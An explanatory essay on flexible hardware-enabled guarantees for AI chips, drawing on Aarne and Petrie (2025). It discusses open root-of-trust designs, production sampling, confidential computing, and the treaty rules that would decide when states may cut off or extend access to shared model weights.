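Open designs would let both governments inspect the design of the chip they have to trust. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, and seL4 is an open operating-system kernel small enough to allow mathematical proofs about its code. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) names all three as possible starting points for hardware that rival states could accept. The paper is the third part of a study commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

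A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed addition to an AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) divides it into a guarantee processor, which checks or restricts what the chip does, and a secure enclosure, which protects against tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) requires the devices to be fully auditable and to resist tampering by states. Current confidential computing meets neither requirement.

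Reading a design may not be enough to trust it. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted subtle weaknesses in two public American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. If that fails, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. They describe an increase in security costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's price as tolerable. However, either bloc could lock the device by building a processor that disagreed on purpose.

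Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the chips the other uses, since it has a reason to make them hard to open. For the example server, the provider's side would build the case and the host state would supply the building. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc build the other's guarantee processor, because the maker could hide a way to restrict the other bloc's chips.

Openness doesn't guarantee that the devices leaving the factory are unaltered. Aarne and Petrie propose that the parties jointly supervise production and thoroughly test a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. That is a reasonable defence against secretly training a large model, which takes many chips. But stealing a model may take only one compromised device, as they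 point out, and the same inspection would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

Nobody has built this hardware for AI chips at the security level the proposal needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure as the likely main difficulties. It presents tamper-evident chips as more achievable, with an estimate of one to five years, but these reveal tampering without preventing it.

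The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) already describes multilateral control, in which states set and update shared rules through a common cryptographic mechanism. Aarne and Petrie's proposal is the closest to the arrangement considered here. Leading states would share models with other states' protected devices in a way that "could not be retracted", and the recipients could use the models privately but not extract the weights. In a stronger version, a device would not deploy a new model until it had confirmed that the other states had received it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party.

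Those who propose guaranteeing access to shared AI weights after a political break present it as one of several ways to preserve a balance of power, and they call such guarantees radical and speculative. No public record shows that rival states have tried it. Existing deployments of GPU confidential computing are commercial.

### Theft, misuse and broken chips after a guarantee

A design that stops the provider from withholding a key or letting a lease lapse prevents it from cutting off the host state for political reasons, but also removes its means of responding when something goes wrong.

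How much the provider loses depends on whether the host has already copied the weights. If it has, the provider could still punish it by stopping the official server, but that wouldn't make the weights secret again. The loss is greater when researchers have just found a flaw that the host hasn't yet exploited, because the provider could no longer use the lease to force a fix.

If officials in the host state misused the model to plan cyberattacks, stopping the server would end that use at once, whether or not the weights were safe. But the CVM that hides the officials' prompts from the provider also hides evidence of misuse, so the provider could rarely prove an accusation or the host state disprove it.

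Some rules considered for flexHEG devices explicitly favor access. Aarne and Petrie consider letting authorities irrevocably approve certain workloads, such as running a model that they have confirmed to be safe. They also describe a "ratchet", under which rules may only become more permissive. They concede in a footnote that nobody could then force users to patch a security flaw in the original firmware. Similarly, authorities could not withdraw an irrevocable approval if they turned out to have been wrong about the model.

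### Agreed grounds, notice periods and votes

The two governments could agree in advance on the grounds for a cutoff. This works best for faults that outsiders can check. For example, a laboratory in a third country could test whether a published attack extracts keys from a given processor with a given firmware version. A clause about misuse would either let the provider act on suspicion or require an inspector to read the users' prompts. Such inspections would undo the privacy that made the arrangement attractive to the host state.

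A ninety-day notice period before suspension would give a ministry time to move its work to another model after a political break, but it would also leave the weights exposed for far longer than anyone needs to install a DDRop interposer. The agreement could allow immediate suspension for a broken chip and require notice for everything else, but a provider under political pressure would then have a reason to claim that a chip was broken. To limit that abuse, the suspension could be short and end automatically unless an independent laboratory confirmed the fault. Ending it should not require anyone's signature, because the provider could withhold its own.

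Joint voting rules must also set what happens when nobody acts. If three of five states must approve each renewal, the model stops when three refuse or when three are too busy or too frightened to answer. If three of five must approve a stop, the model keeps running unless they do. An alliance of three could end access under either rule, but under the second it would have to do so openly.

Aarne and Petrie discuss similar choices for software updates. They suggest every update expire after perhaps three months, which forces users to install the next one. If each new update needed the approval of every major state, any one of them could threaten to cut off the others by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let one state, or a majority, extend the current version. They also describe operating licences that any one of several major states could sign, so all of them would have to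 agree to switch a chip off.

Access would be much more likely to continue if any one of the five key holders could extend the lease than if three had to agree. In the crisis described earlier, where each cooperates with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one would sign is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 16% for three of five. However, the host's closest ally could then keep a vulnerable server running against the wishes of the other four. Another danger, according to Aarne and Petrie, is that a state might approve a stricter update in public and secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. They suggest having a tamper-proof device hold each state's signing key and number everything it signs, but leave the details to further research.

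Where a proposal needs k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone, not the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. If three of five votes are required, a state that withholds two leaves three for the others, and the proposal can still pass. A host state that negotiated for two votes, believing they would let it veto a stop order, would be mistaken.

Software can enforce some of these rules. The approved inference program could be written to stop only when it receives a message with three valid signatures, and the host state's experts could confirm this by reviewing the code. The provider couldn't change the rule later without a new image, which the host could decline to install. But software can't make an unwilling state sign a renewal or an unwilling vendor issue a security fix, so any pressure to do so has to come from elsewhere.

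A treaty could provide a sanction through an arbitration panel and money deposited in advance, although a government that thought its security was at stake might accept the fine. In the agreements that Aarne and Petrie consider most stable, a state that breaks the rules expects the others to retaliate by no longer complying either. That may restrain two powers that can hurt each other. A small host state that has nothing the provider's government needs would have little to threaten it with, and would have to find allies among the key holders before the break.
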